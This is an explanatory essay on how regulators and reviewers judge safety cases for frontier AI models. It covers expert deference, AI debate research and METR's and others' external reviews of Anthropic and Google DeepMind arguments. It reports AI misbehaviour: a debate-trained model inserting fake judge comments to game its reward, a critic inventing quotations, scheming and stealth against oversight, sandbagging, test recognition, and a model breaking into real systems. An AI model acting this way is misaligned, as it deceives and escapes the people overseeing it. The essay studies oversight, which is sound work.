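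Bayesian researchers object that dual-process theories treat trust in a source as a shallow cue when it is often rational. They have a point, since credentials may be the best evidence left to a juror who can't follow either expert. But the effect in Cooper and colleagues' experiment looks too large. Both versions of the man's expert had a doctorate and published research, and an impressive expert on the other side contradicted him, yet jurors who heard jargon from the more prestigious version were almost certain that he was right.

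Regulators could also reduce this reliance on credentials at little cost by requiring a plain-language version of each safety case and having an independent specialist confirm that it leaves nothing important out. In the experiment, high credentials gave no advantage with the plain version, which four graduate students in molecular biology judged to contain the same information as the technical one.

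### Regulators who defer

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks committees of outside experts to vote on a new drug, but it does not have to follow their advice. Daval and colleagues (2023) studied votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA went on to approve the drug after 97 percent of favorable votes and withheld approval after 67 percent of unfavorable ones. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) studied votes from 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA disagreed with its committees 22 percent of the time, usually by being stricter. The studies may differ partly because the FDA sometimes rejects a drug and approves it later.

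Frequent agreement between the FDA and its advisory committees does not prove that the agency defers to them. The FDA's own scientists review the same data and help frame the committees' questions, so both may reach the same answer for the same reasons. Because the agency can judge the evidence itself, it can also overrule a committee it thinks is wrong. Few governments could do that yet with expert advice on a frontier model.

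The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator relies on the company it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes some of Boeing's employees to check designs on its behalf, because they know the aircraft well and the FAA cannot check everything. One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly.

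A US House committee investigated and reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would react to such a fault within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about this, and none told the FAA. In a 2016 survey of these employees, 39 percent of respondents said they perceived potential undue pressure.

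Boeing's engineers would have looked excellent by Goldman's first three sources of evidence, but the fourth, their interests, was the obvious reason for concern. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve each of these employees individually. This gives the FAA more say over whom it trusts, although Boeing still pays them.

### Assessing the decision-maker's understanding

A person who approves a frontier model has to defer on some points, and Barrett and colleagues' proposal for testing decision-makers' understanding allows for this. In the written case for "I understand this well enough to decide", the decision-maker labels each part of the safety case as "direct grasp" or "warranted deference". Direct grasp means they can reconstruct and defend that part themselves. To claim warranted deference, they must know what role the part plays and give grounds for trusting the people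 who produced it.

A decision-maker can leave a gap in their understanding if the decision does not depend on it. For example, an executive may need only the result of a test, not an understanding of how it works. If the decision does depend on the gap, the executive must fill it, justify deferring to someone else, or not decide. Under this rule, an FAA manager approving the 737 MAX would have had to write down that the approval depended on pilots reacting within four seconds, and why Boeing's assurance that they would was sufficient. That might have prompted the manager to ask for the simulator results.

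Some of the proposed tests are meant to catch people who have only absorbed a polished document. The decision-maker has to defend the case without help from AI and find the flaw in a plausible piece of AI-written reasoning. Another part of the assessment checks whether the decision-maker considered alternatives. If an executive understands why a model is safe enough for general release but never considered releasing it to a few customers first, Barrett and colleagues count that as a failure of understanding, even if the executive passes everything else.

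Barrett and colleagues also ask decision-makers to record any unease they feel about a case and to investigate it as a possible sign that someone has played down an awkward fact. This is sensible, because writers can make a case highly coherent by leaving out whatever doesn't fit. But an executive who wants to release the model has little reason to admit unease.

The weakest part of the proposal is the grounds for deference. An executive could write that the safety team includes leading experts, which would rely on credentials just as the mock jurors did. A regulator could instead insist on answers to the critical questions about expert judgment, and ask whether anyone independent of the trusted people had checked the same point. But somebody has to assess those answers, and an assessor who doesn't understand the safety case may be as easy to impress as the executive was.

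## Adversarial review and debate

A decision-maker who cannot assess a safety case can ask for an adversarial review, in which a critic tries to show that the argument fails. People who write a safety case have little reason to search hard for a fact that would invalidate it, and even less to show that fact to the reader. A critic whose job is to find faults has reason to do both. The critic may list separate objections or build a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. Outside reviewers have built a counter-case for a safety case from Google DeepMind.

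A critic who finds nothing also provides evidence that a safety case is sound, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the critic is to find a real flaw. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the case has a fatal flaw, and the critic never reports a flaw that isn't there. If the critic would find a real flaw 80 percent of the time and finds nothing, the reader's confidence in the case should rise to 83 percent. If the critic would find a real flaw only 20 percent of the time, it should rise to 56 percent. The developer can announce in both cases that its argument survived adversarial review.

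The method needs four things:

- A capable critic. For a frontier model, this usually means someone who knows about as much as the developer's own staff.
- Access to the evidence. The critic needs the test records as well as the finished document.
- A judge who can check single steps. The judge does not have to understand the whole case, but must be able to tell who is right once the dispute has narrowed to a question such as whether the testers gave the model a web browser.
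- A rule for ending the exchange. Without one, either side can win by outlasting the other.

### People assigned to disagree

Management researchers have studied two ways of organizing disagreement. In devil's advocacy, someone criticizes a proposed plan without offering another. In dialectical inquiry, someone builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the group debates the two. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than unopposed expert advice, while the results for dialectical inquiry were less clear. The finding on devil's advocacy is mildly encouraging for safety reviews, where the critic usually attacks the developer's case instead of writing a rival one, though the laboratory tasks were far simpler than judging a frontier model.

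The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported in 2001 that groups came up with more and better solutions to a problem when one member sincerely disagreed with the majority than when someone played devil's advocate. This may be because people dismiss objections more easily when they know the speaker doesn't believe them. The experiment didn't measure how accurately groups judge an argument. If the finding carries over, the dissent report that OpenAI requires for its training runs will be more useful when its author doubts that the run is safe.

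Similarly, AI critics may be more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports this effect in debates, though the debates were about subjective questions with no correct answer.

### Debate between AI systems

Adversarial review could also help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue for different answers to a question, with a reward for the one that a human judge decides gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Later researchers have often used a weaker AI model as the judge.

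In Irving and colleagues' example, one debater recommends a vacation in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. Bali sounds better until the first debater points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt ready to decide after any of these statements, and would sometimes have been wrong. The debate therefore continues until one side concedes that it can't say anything more to change the judge's mind.

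Debates can be short because they follow only one line of argument. Suppose an argument has a million steps, one of them false. Its defender states what the first half establishes, the critic says which half contains the error, and they do the same with that half. After about 20 rounds only one step is left, and the judge can check it. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited computing power can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They present the result as an analogy, since real judges are people and real debaters are not perfect.

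The only experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. A classifier that saw six pixels of a digit was right 59.4 percent of the time. When two competing programs chose which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose to 88.9 percent.

### Flaws that nobody can find

A critic can narrow an argument down to one false step only if they can tell which part contains it. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano had people debate physics questions, and in 2020 Barnes described how a dishonest debater could exploit this by building a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither side can locate the error. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

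*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a debater who claims that a huge number is prime when it isn't. A quick test shows that the number has factors without showing what they are. The debater divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. The critic knows that one of these claims is false, but finding out which would mean factoring the number, a task so hard that some encryption depends on it.

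A safety case could create the same difficulty. Suppose a developer claims that its model will not sabotage research, and supports this with separate claims about thousands of kinds of task. A critic may have good general evidence that the model is untrustworthy but no idea which tasks it would sabotage. The critic can honestly say only that one of the claims must be wrong, without knowing which, and a critic with no evidence could say the same.

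In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution, the critic, called the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then has to challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a human judges the last step. The prover loses if its claim has a flaw that neither side can find. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false, neither side can tell which, and the estimator gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks, the estimate is probably off by only 10 percentage points, so the prover earns little.

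Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under this procedure, an honest prover can win against any estimator if it can answer its own subclaims correctly and its argument is stable. They also prove that an honest estimator can defeat a dishonest prover on average, even when the argument is obfuscated, using not much more compute than the prover. The compute required grows steeply with the number of subclaims in each step, so the proof applies only to arguments that a prover can split into a few parts at a time.

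Stability measures how quickly doubts about the parts of an argument add up to doubt about the conclusion. If no subclaim has more than a probability ε of being wrong, then in an argument with stability ρ

probability that the conclusion fails ≤ ρ × ε

A low ρ means the argument is sturdy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the table's value for the two-thirds majority, and the other values follow from their definition of ρ.

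| Structure of the argument | ρ |
|---|---|
| Two lines of evidence, either of which is enough | 1 |
| A majority of studies decides, and two-thirds support the claim | 4 |
| Five claims that must all be true | 5 |
| A majority of 99 studies decides, and 50 support the claim | 50 |
| Fifty claims that must all be true | 50 |

For claims that must all be true, the formula gives the same limit as the sum-of-doubts calculation. The procedure rejects fragile arguments even when they are true, because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated false ones. A developer whose case needs all fifty of its claims to hold would have to add backup evidence or lose. This rule is reasonable when people can judge each claim only roughly, but some safe models would fail the review.

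The first version of the proof used a definition of stability that did not support the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined the paper found the error and fixed it in a revision dated July 2026.

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen have since designed a simpler procedure. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the critic may either show that the argument is too fragile, which wins the debate, or choose a subclaim to dispute. Suppose a developer says that 66 of 99 papers support an assumption, when fewer than half do. At least 17 of the 66 do not support it, so a critic who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of exposing the falsehood. Ten random checks would expose it about 94 percent of the time.

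The odds get worse if each paper's claim depends on further claims. With three such layers, a single debate might have only a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false statement, and it would take about 300 debates to be 99 percent sure of finding one. Checking everything could involve nearly a million statements. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each side's best strategy on every individual question, whereas the earlier proof showed this only on average. They also prove that no procedure can do substantially better without assuming something about how human judgment works. Both proofs assume that the judge answers the last, simple question correctly.

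### How accurate the judges are

Early experiments tested debate on questions about a story that the debaters could read and quote from but the judge could not read. One- and two-turn debates did not help in 2022, but longer ones later did. The debaters were people in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and AI models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then trained models to debate, which made judges more accurate.

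| Debaters and subject | Judges | Comparison | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, hidden story (2023) | People | 74%, with one adviser | 84% |
| AI models, hidden story (2024) | People | 60%, with no help | 88% |
| AI models, hidden story (2024) | AI models | 48%, with no help | 76% |
| AI models, unfamiliar science (2026) | People | 41%, before the debate | 58% |

The judge in the hidden-story experiments is like a regulator who cannot see a developer's records and depends on others to quote them. The experiments are less informative about whether debate helps a judge who already has the evidence. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the story too, so part of the benefit probably came from finding the right passage.

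The last row of the table comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a set of experiments with 507 people. Participants judged claims on ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, and about half started with a false belief about their subject. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41 to 58 percent. Accuracy was about 50 percent after questioning a single AI adviser, which might argue for either answer. Debate therefore corrected some mistaken beliefs, but 42 percent of participants were still wrong at the end, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

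Carro and colleagues also tested ways to combine several judges. People who read a debate and then voted, with votes weighted by confidence, reached 65 percent accuracy. Judges who discussed the debate after reading it did not improve, staying at about 62 percent. Requiring consensus did harm in panels of identical AI judges. When most of a panel had started with the correct belief, its accuracy fell from 93 to 82 percent during the discussion. A review body would probably do better to collect its members' verdicts separately before they meet.

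Judges also respond to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI-written debates about which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side exploited a known bias by repeating an early piece of information, writing at greater length, using faulty logic or using jargon. On average, these techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) toward the side that used them, whether or not it was right. No single technique had a statistically significant effect on its own. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so the techniques may typically have a smaller effect.

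Only 30 percent of people noticed which side was using such a technique. They chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. People who cited physical evidence for their decision were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who gave only other reasons. The people who focused on evidence may have been better judges to begin with, so it is unclear whether telling everyone to focus on it would help.

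Liu and colleagues found a larger gap for speaking order. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the gap could be due to the two stories in which the correct side spoke first being easier. The study also had no group that judged without a debate, so it shows that tricks work within debates but not whether people judge better without a debate.

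Groups of AI models can respond to social pressure more strongly than people do. In *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, from November 2026, Mao, Xu and colleagues gave five AI agents a question and a mix of safe and dangerous advice from the web. A separate model read their discussion and decided what to recommend. Only the social setting changed between conditions.

| Setting | Dangerous advice adopted, 3 agents | Dangerous advice adopted, 5 agents |
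|---|---|---|
| Neutral discussion | 0% | 0% |
| An agent with a senior title argues for it | 14% | 86% |
| Its supporters sound certain and the others hedge | 33% | 100% |
| Most agents argue for it | 68% | 100% |

These figures are for one DeepSeek model, and three other models gave broadly similar results. All four are well behind the best models of late 2026. The agents also held a group discussion, while Irving and colleagues' debaters compete for a judge's verdict. Still, the experiment shows that adding reviewers can make a verdict worse if they influence one another.

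To keep the deciding model from adopting dangerous advice, Mao and colleagues had it reach a provisional decision from the evidence alone, then read the discussion with names, titles and expressions of certainty removed. It could change its decision only if the discussion pointed to evidence it had missed. Adoption of dangerous advice fell to 2 percent or less in every setting. Human reviewers could follow the same steps with almost no extra effort.

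### When AI writes both sides

When a developer and a critic both use AI to write their arguments, they will tend to use whatever wording persuades the judge. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), about 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with AI models. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate.

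Training against a fallible judge can have the same effect. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems and rewarded it for convincing a weaker model, the judge, that its answers were right. The judge's approval kept rising while the answers got worse. The trained model learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge, and 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained them.

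The researchers largely prevented this by training the same model to act as a critic as well, which kept the judge accurate for much longer. The share of correct answers peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6 percent and then held steady. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, but such answers would not exist for a question like whether a model is safe.

The critic exploited the judge too. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. With a weaker judge, it regularly invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often accepted these claims. The judge did better when the solver could reply. The researchers had told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because winning brought more reward. They think debate training will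 probably teach debaters to fool the judge unless someone restricts them. But a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle flaw.

An AI critic also doesn't help if the judge can't or won't check what it writes. Elasky and colleagues compared five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, too few to establish a rule. In each pair, a stronger model proposed and criticized answers and a weaker one judged them. A critic helped in three of the pairs, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge worked through the critic's claims for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarized what the critic had written. Among the correct verdicts the researchers examined, one judge had checked the answer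 in at least 67 percent when it worked alone, but in at most 31 percent when it had a critic.

In Elasky and colleagues' study, a single critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rebuttals neither helped nor hurt. This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that a reply helped a weak judge. However, Kenton and colleagues' critic had learned to bluff through training, while Elasky and colleagues' critic was not rewarded for winning and could agree with the answer. A safety review in which the critic gains by finding fault should therefore give the developer at least one reply.

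If the developer and the critic both use AI, the judge should give little weight to how well either side writes. The judge should instead count an objection or reply only if it cites a record, such as a test transcript, that the judge can open. This would expose invented quotations immediately. It would not help with an obfuscated argument, because every record the judge opens may be accurate. In that case, the developer should have to show that its conclusion would hold despite a few errors.

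## What outside reviewers accepted and rejected in published safety cases

Between October 2025 and November 2026, outside reviewers published at least six assessments of safety arguments for frontier models. A six-person team reviewed a safety case from Google DeepMind, and METR reviewed Anthropic's arguments five times. METR agreed every time that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it grew more critical of Anthropic's reasoning.

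### Google DeepMind's case on scheming

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument concerns two abilities: stealth, which is getting around oversight unnoticed, and situational awareness, which is a model's understanding of what it is and what setting it is working in.

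1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model needs both the stealth of a highly skilled human and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

DeepMind supported step 1 with published research and its own analysis of threats, and step 2 with tests on stand-in tasks. Step 2 holds if the model lacks either stealth or awareness. A reader who is 80 percent confident that it lacks each one should be 96 percent confident that it lacks at least one, if the two are independent. But the whole argument also depends on step 1, so a reader who is only 70 percent sure of step 1 can be at most 70 percent confident that the argument works, however good the tests are.

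The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, and together they spent about four person-months. They worked mainly from public documents, though DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft at the end. Each reviewer read the case alone before the group discussed it. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that the system was unsafe.

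To support step 1, DeepMind had claimed that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally skilled at hiding what they do. It inferred that a model under similar oversight would need the same skill. The reviewers answered with two counterexamples:

- On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The estimated losses were at least $2 billion in the UK alone.
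- On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

In both cases, a change went straight into an important system and the ordinary checks failed, which caused the damage without anyone needing to hide anything.

CrowdStrike is the stronger example. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition, which includes losses above $1 billion, and Knight Capital lost less than half of that. Both events were accidents, whereas a model with the goal of causing such a failure would first have to get through training and testing without revealing that goal. But the harmful act itself could look like an honest mistake, which might take much less skill than DeepMind assumed. DeepMind described its evidence on this point as "threat modelling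 and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph about how well companies have overseen their employees in the past, with no worked examples.

The reviewers then weighed the test results. They reported their judgments in words instead of likelihood ratios because the tests overlapped and any numbers would have been highly subjective. For both stealth and situational awareness, they found moderate confirmation that the model did poorly on the kinds of task DeepMind had designed, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked these abilities in real use.

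They also built three counter-cases:

- DeepMind relied too heavily on tests. It had not ruled out sandbagging, its tests of situational awareness were narrow, and its stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested. It had also not made clear what tools and memory the model would have in use.
- DeepMind relied too heavily on human oversight without specifying what the oversight consisted of. Models work faster than employees and on a larger scale, copies of a model tend to fail in the same way, and people who have to check too much output get tired or trust it too readily.
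- DeepMind offered evidence only about the product. In aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, a company must also show that its processes and organization are sound.

The third counter-case resembles Feakins, Habli and Morgan's complaint that developers write safety cases only about a finished model. The DeepMind reviewers found that the published case lacked four things a safety engineer would expect: a description of the system and its surroundings, an analysis of the hazards, safety requirements based on that analysis, and a judgment of how rigorous the evidence has to be.

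These omissions affect how much evidence the safety case needs. DeepMind wrote that the case covered "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. A mistake could do far more damage if the model were deployed across Google. DeepMind also had commercial reasons to improve its models' situational awareness, since a model that understands its setting is more useful. The reviewers therefore wanted the safety case to include a description of the behavior that would show the case no longer held.

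The review also has limits. The reviewers judged the safety case by the standards for a release, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on one or had written it as research. Some of the missing analysis may exist inside the company. The exchange stopped after one round, so DeepMind's best answers to the counter-cases are not on record. Because Bloomfield was on the review team, the team's good opinion of Assurance 2.0, the method it used, is not independent evidence.

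The reviewers rejected the argument as a basis for a high-stakes decision, but they did not decide whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. They also praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and for being more explicit about its reasoning than most developers, and this openness allowed them to find so many faults.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic began with a practice run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. They examined nine routes to catastrophe. Their three general claims about Claude Opus 4 were that it was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

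For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, sample data from its alignment tests, written answers, and interviews with key employees. METR also had Anthropic complete a checklist of assumptions the verdict was likely to depend on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or its supporting documents.

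METR agreed with 14 of the 16 Anthropic claims it rated and mostly agreed with the other two. It found no problem serious enough to overturn the main conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The final version listed nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic revised its report in response. DeepMind's reviewers had no chance to prompt such revisions.

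METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might act on misaligned tendencies "instinctually", without revealing them in its reasoning. METR also rejected Anthropic's argument that hiding its abilities would not help a misaligned model achieve most strategic goals, since such a model might be waiting for a better opportunity. METR still considered the risk low because of experience with earlier models and because Opus 4 wasn't very capable. METR thought Opus 4 might reliably do some hour-long software tasks if given very expensive supporting software, but that sabotage would probably require far more general ability than that.

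Anthropic also published an internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. The company's Alignment Stress-Testing Team had shared an unredacted draft of it with METR, so METR could see which weaknesses insiders had already identified. Internal reviewers know the company well enough to ask about things an outsider has never heard of. But they work for Anthropic, so an internal review is most useful to outsiders who can investigate the reviewers' doubts.

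In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR received five passages missing from the public version and used its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. It was most concerned that Anthropic's alignment assessment might miss misbehavior because the model could recognize tests. The assessment had already missed some minor misbehavior that METR knew about. METR was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities.

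That record was less reassuring than it seemed. The model that broke into real systems in the January incident was an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic found the incident only while assembling transcripts for METR, before METR had read any of them. METR's statement was accurate because this happened in testing rather than in public use. Still, the incident shows that a model can have a clean record because nobody has looked in the right place.

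METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) is the clearest case of a reviewer accepting a conclusion but not the argument for it. The review agreed that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development, but found that the survey of 16 staff on which Anthropic mainly relied provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

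Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which favored its conclusion. The error makes little difference to the statistics. If none of 16 randomly chosen employees says yes, up to 17 percent of all employees might still say yes (the upper limit of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval). With 15 answers, the limit is 18 percent. But a reader of the public report could not have found the error without seeing the individual answers.

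METR agreed with Anthropic because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do this kind of research in key fields, and there were no public reports of it automating any of those fields.

Jurkovic and colleagues' October 2026 review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment was relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the company's August report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version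 made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), covered automated research again, this time with much more access. It found that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR internal training measurements and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let it interview researchers. METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models themselves.

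Brinsa compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The company said publicly that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just under two, and it added that the speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public sentence was consistent with 1.97, but most readers would have taken it to mean a speed-up further below two.

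METR itself also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast by October, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave this little weight, as it had the survey in May. People can write code much faster and still have to wait for a training run to finish.

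| Review | Access and time | Verdict on the conclusion | Verdict on the argument | Evidence that mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, scheming (April 2026) | Public documents; about four person-months | None | Important gaps; test results only weakly confirm inability in real use | Counterexamples and missing analysis |
| Anthropic, sabotage (October 2025) | Unredacted report, internal data, interviews; several rounds of revision | Agreed | Mostly adequate | Limited capability; earlier models |
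| Anthropic, sabotage (March 2026) | Unredacted report and other materials; review published a month after the report | Agreed | Several weak claims | Weeks of public use without major incidents or dramatic new abilities |
| Anthropic, automated research (May 2026) | Some internal materials; review published about three months after the report | Agreed | Inadequate | METR's own tests; no public reports of automated research |
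| Anthropic, misalignment (October 2026) | Internal report only; relatively lightweight | Agreed, as a best guess | Far from adequate | Limited capability |
| Anthropic, automated research (November 2026) | Extensive internal data and interviews; 11 weeks of access | Agreed that risk was low | Disputed whether the models were below the warning threshold | Mostly redacted |

### Agreeing with a conclusion for other reasons

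Reviewers clearly accepted a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it only in the May and October 2026 reviews. They did so in part in the March and November reviews. METR accepted both the argument and the conclusion in October 2025, and the DeepMind reviewers never gave a verdict on the conclusion. Five of the six reviews come from one organization looking at one developer, so they are weak evidence of how reviewers behave in general.

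A reviewer can reasonably accept a safety case's conclusion while finding its argument poor. METR tests models itself and can see what happens after a release, so it often has better evidence than the report it is reviewing. A reviewer who is 97 percent sure that a model is harmless before reading a safety case may still be 97 percent sure after finding that the case is poor. That agreement comes from the reviewer's other evidence and should not count in the safety case's favor. Mowshowitz (2026) separates METR's verdicts on the method and the risk in a section heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". A company or journalist who quotes only the second half of such a verdict makes the review sound like an endorsement of the report.

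A less flattering explanation is that reviewers find it easier to criticize a company's reasoning than to say that its model is dangerous. Criticizing the reasoning leads to a better report, while calling the model dangerous could lose the company a great deal of money and end the reviewer's access. METR's harsh language about Anthropic's evidence doesn't rule this out, because all of it is directed at the argument. The November review is better evidence of METR's independence, since it contradicted Anthropic on whether the models were below one of the company's own thresholds.

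Nobody has yet seen how METR would respond to a model that was too dangerous. Its five agreements would be more informative if it had also rejected an unsafe model, or had said beforehand which results would make it disagree. In 2025, METR similarly recommended that Anthropic spell out which evidence was critical enough to change the conclusion.

Most of these reviews also came too late to affect a release. Anthropic's August report described its models as of July 15. METR published its misalignment review 97 days after that date and its review of automated research 113 days after it. METR does test some models before release, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, but testing a model differs from reviewing the developer's argument that it is safe. Feakins and colleagues would presumably object that even a review on the day of release comes after most of the decisions that make a system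 safe or unsafe.

### As models become more capable

Evidence of limited capability mattered in at least four of METR's five reviews. It is good evidence because a model that cannot carry out a complex plan is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whatever its goals. But it stops applying as models become more capable. In 2025 Anthropic could say that Opus 4 often failed at tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, a claim it could no longer make about its models at the end of 2026.

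A simple calculation shows how much depends on this evidence. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to be capable of causing one, to have goals that lead it to try, and to get past the safeguards. A reviewer puts the chance of the first at 1 percent, the chance of the second (given the first) at 10 percent, and the chance of the third (given the other two) at 50 percent:

0.01 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.0005

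In this invented example, the risk is 0.05 percent, which is a 1 percent chance that the model is capable enough multiplied by a 5 percent combined chance of bad goals and failed safeguards. If the next model has a 50 percent chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises 50-fold to 2.5 percent. To bring it back down to 0.05 percent, the developer would have to reduce the combined chance of bad goals and failed safeguards from 5 percent to 0.1 percent. This is why a reviewer could accept weak evidence about goals and safeguards in 2025 but should not accept the same evidence for a much more capable model.

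The reviews give little reason to think that the other evidence is improving fast enough. METR doubted in March whether Anthropic's alignment assessment would detect misbehavior, and in October it had similar doubts about the company's methods in general. METR also lists two exercises in 2026 in which outsiders spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in a company's internal monitoring, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Both found new vulnerabilities. Such exercises are a good use of outside reviewers because companies can fix what they find, but these results are also a reason not to assume that monitoring will make up for the loss of inability arguments.

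In March, METR gave some weight to the lack of incidents during public use. This will also be weaker evidence as models become more capable, because they may be better at hiding misbehavior.

### How independent the reviewers are

Anthropic has the right to veto or redact METR's reviews. To its credit, it neither vetoed nor redacted the October 2026 review, which was very critical, and METR made only minor changes after receiving the company's comments. But if a developer with a veto blocks one review in three, the reviews that readers see will look more favorable than the full set, unless the reviewers are free to say that a veto took place.

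Redaction can be harmless. In 2025 METR compared the public and unredacted versions of Anthropic's report and found the omissions small, clearly marked and justified. The only ones important to its verdict concerned how much more computation had gone into newer models and how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it notes. The heavy redactions in November, by contrast, removed evidence that was central to METR's conclusions.

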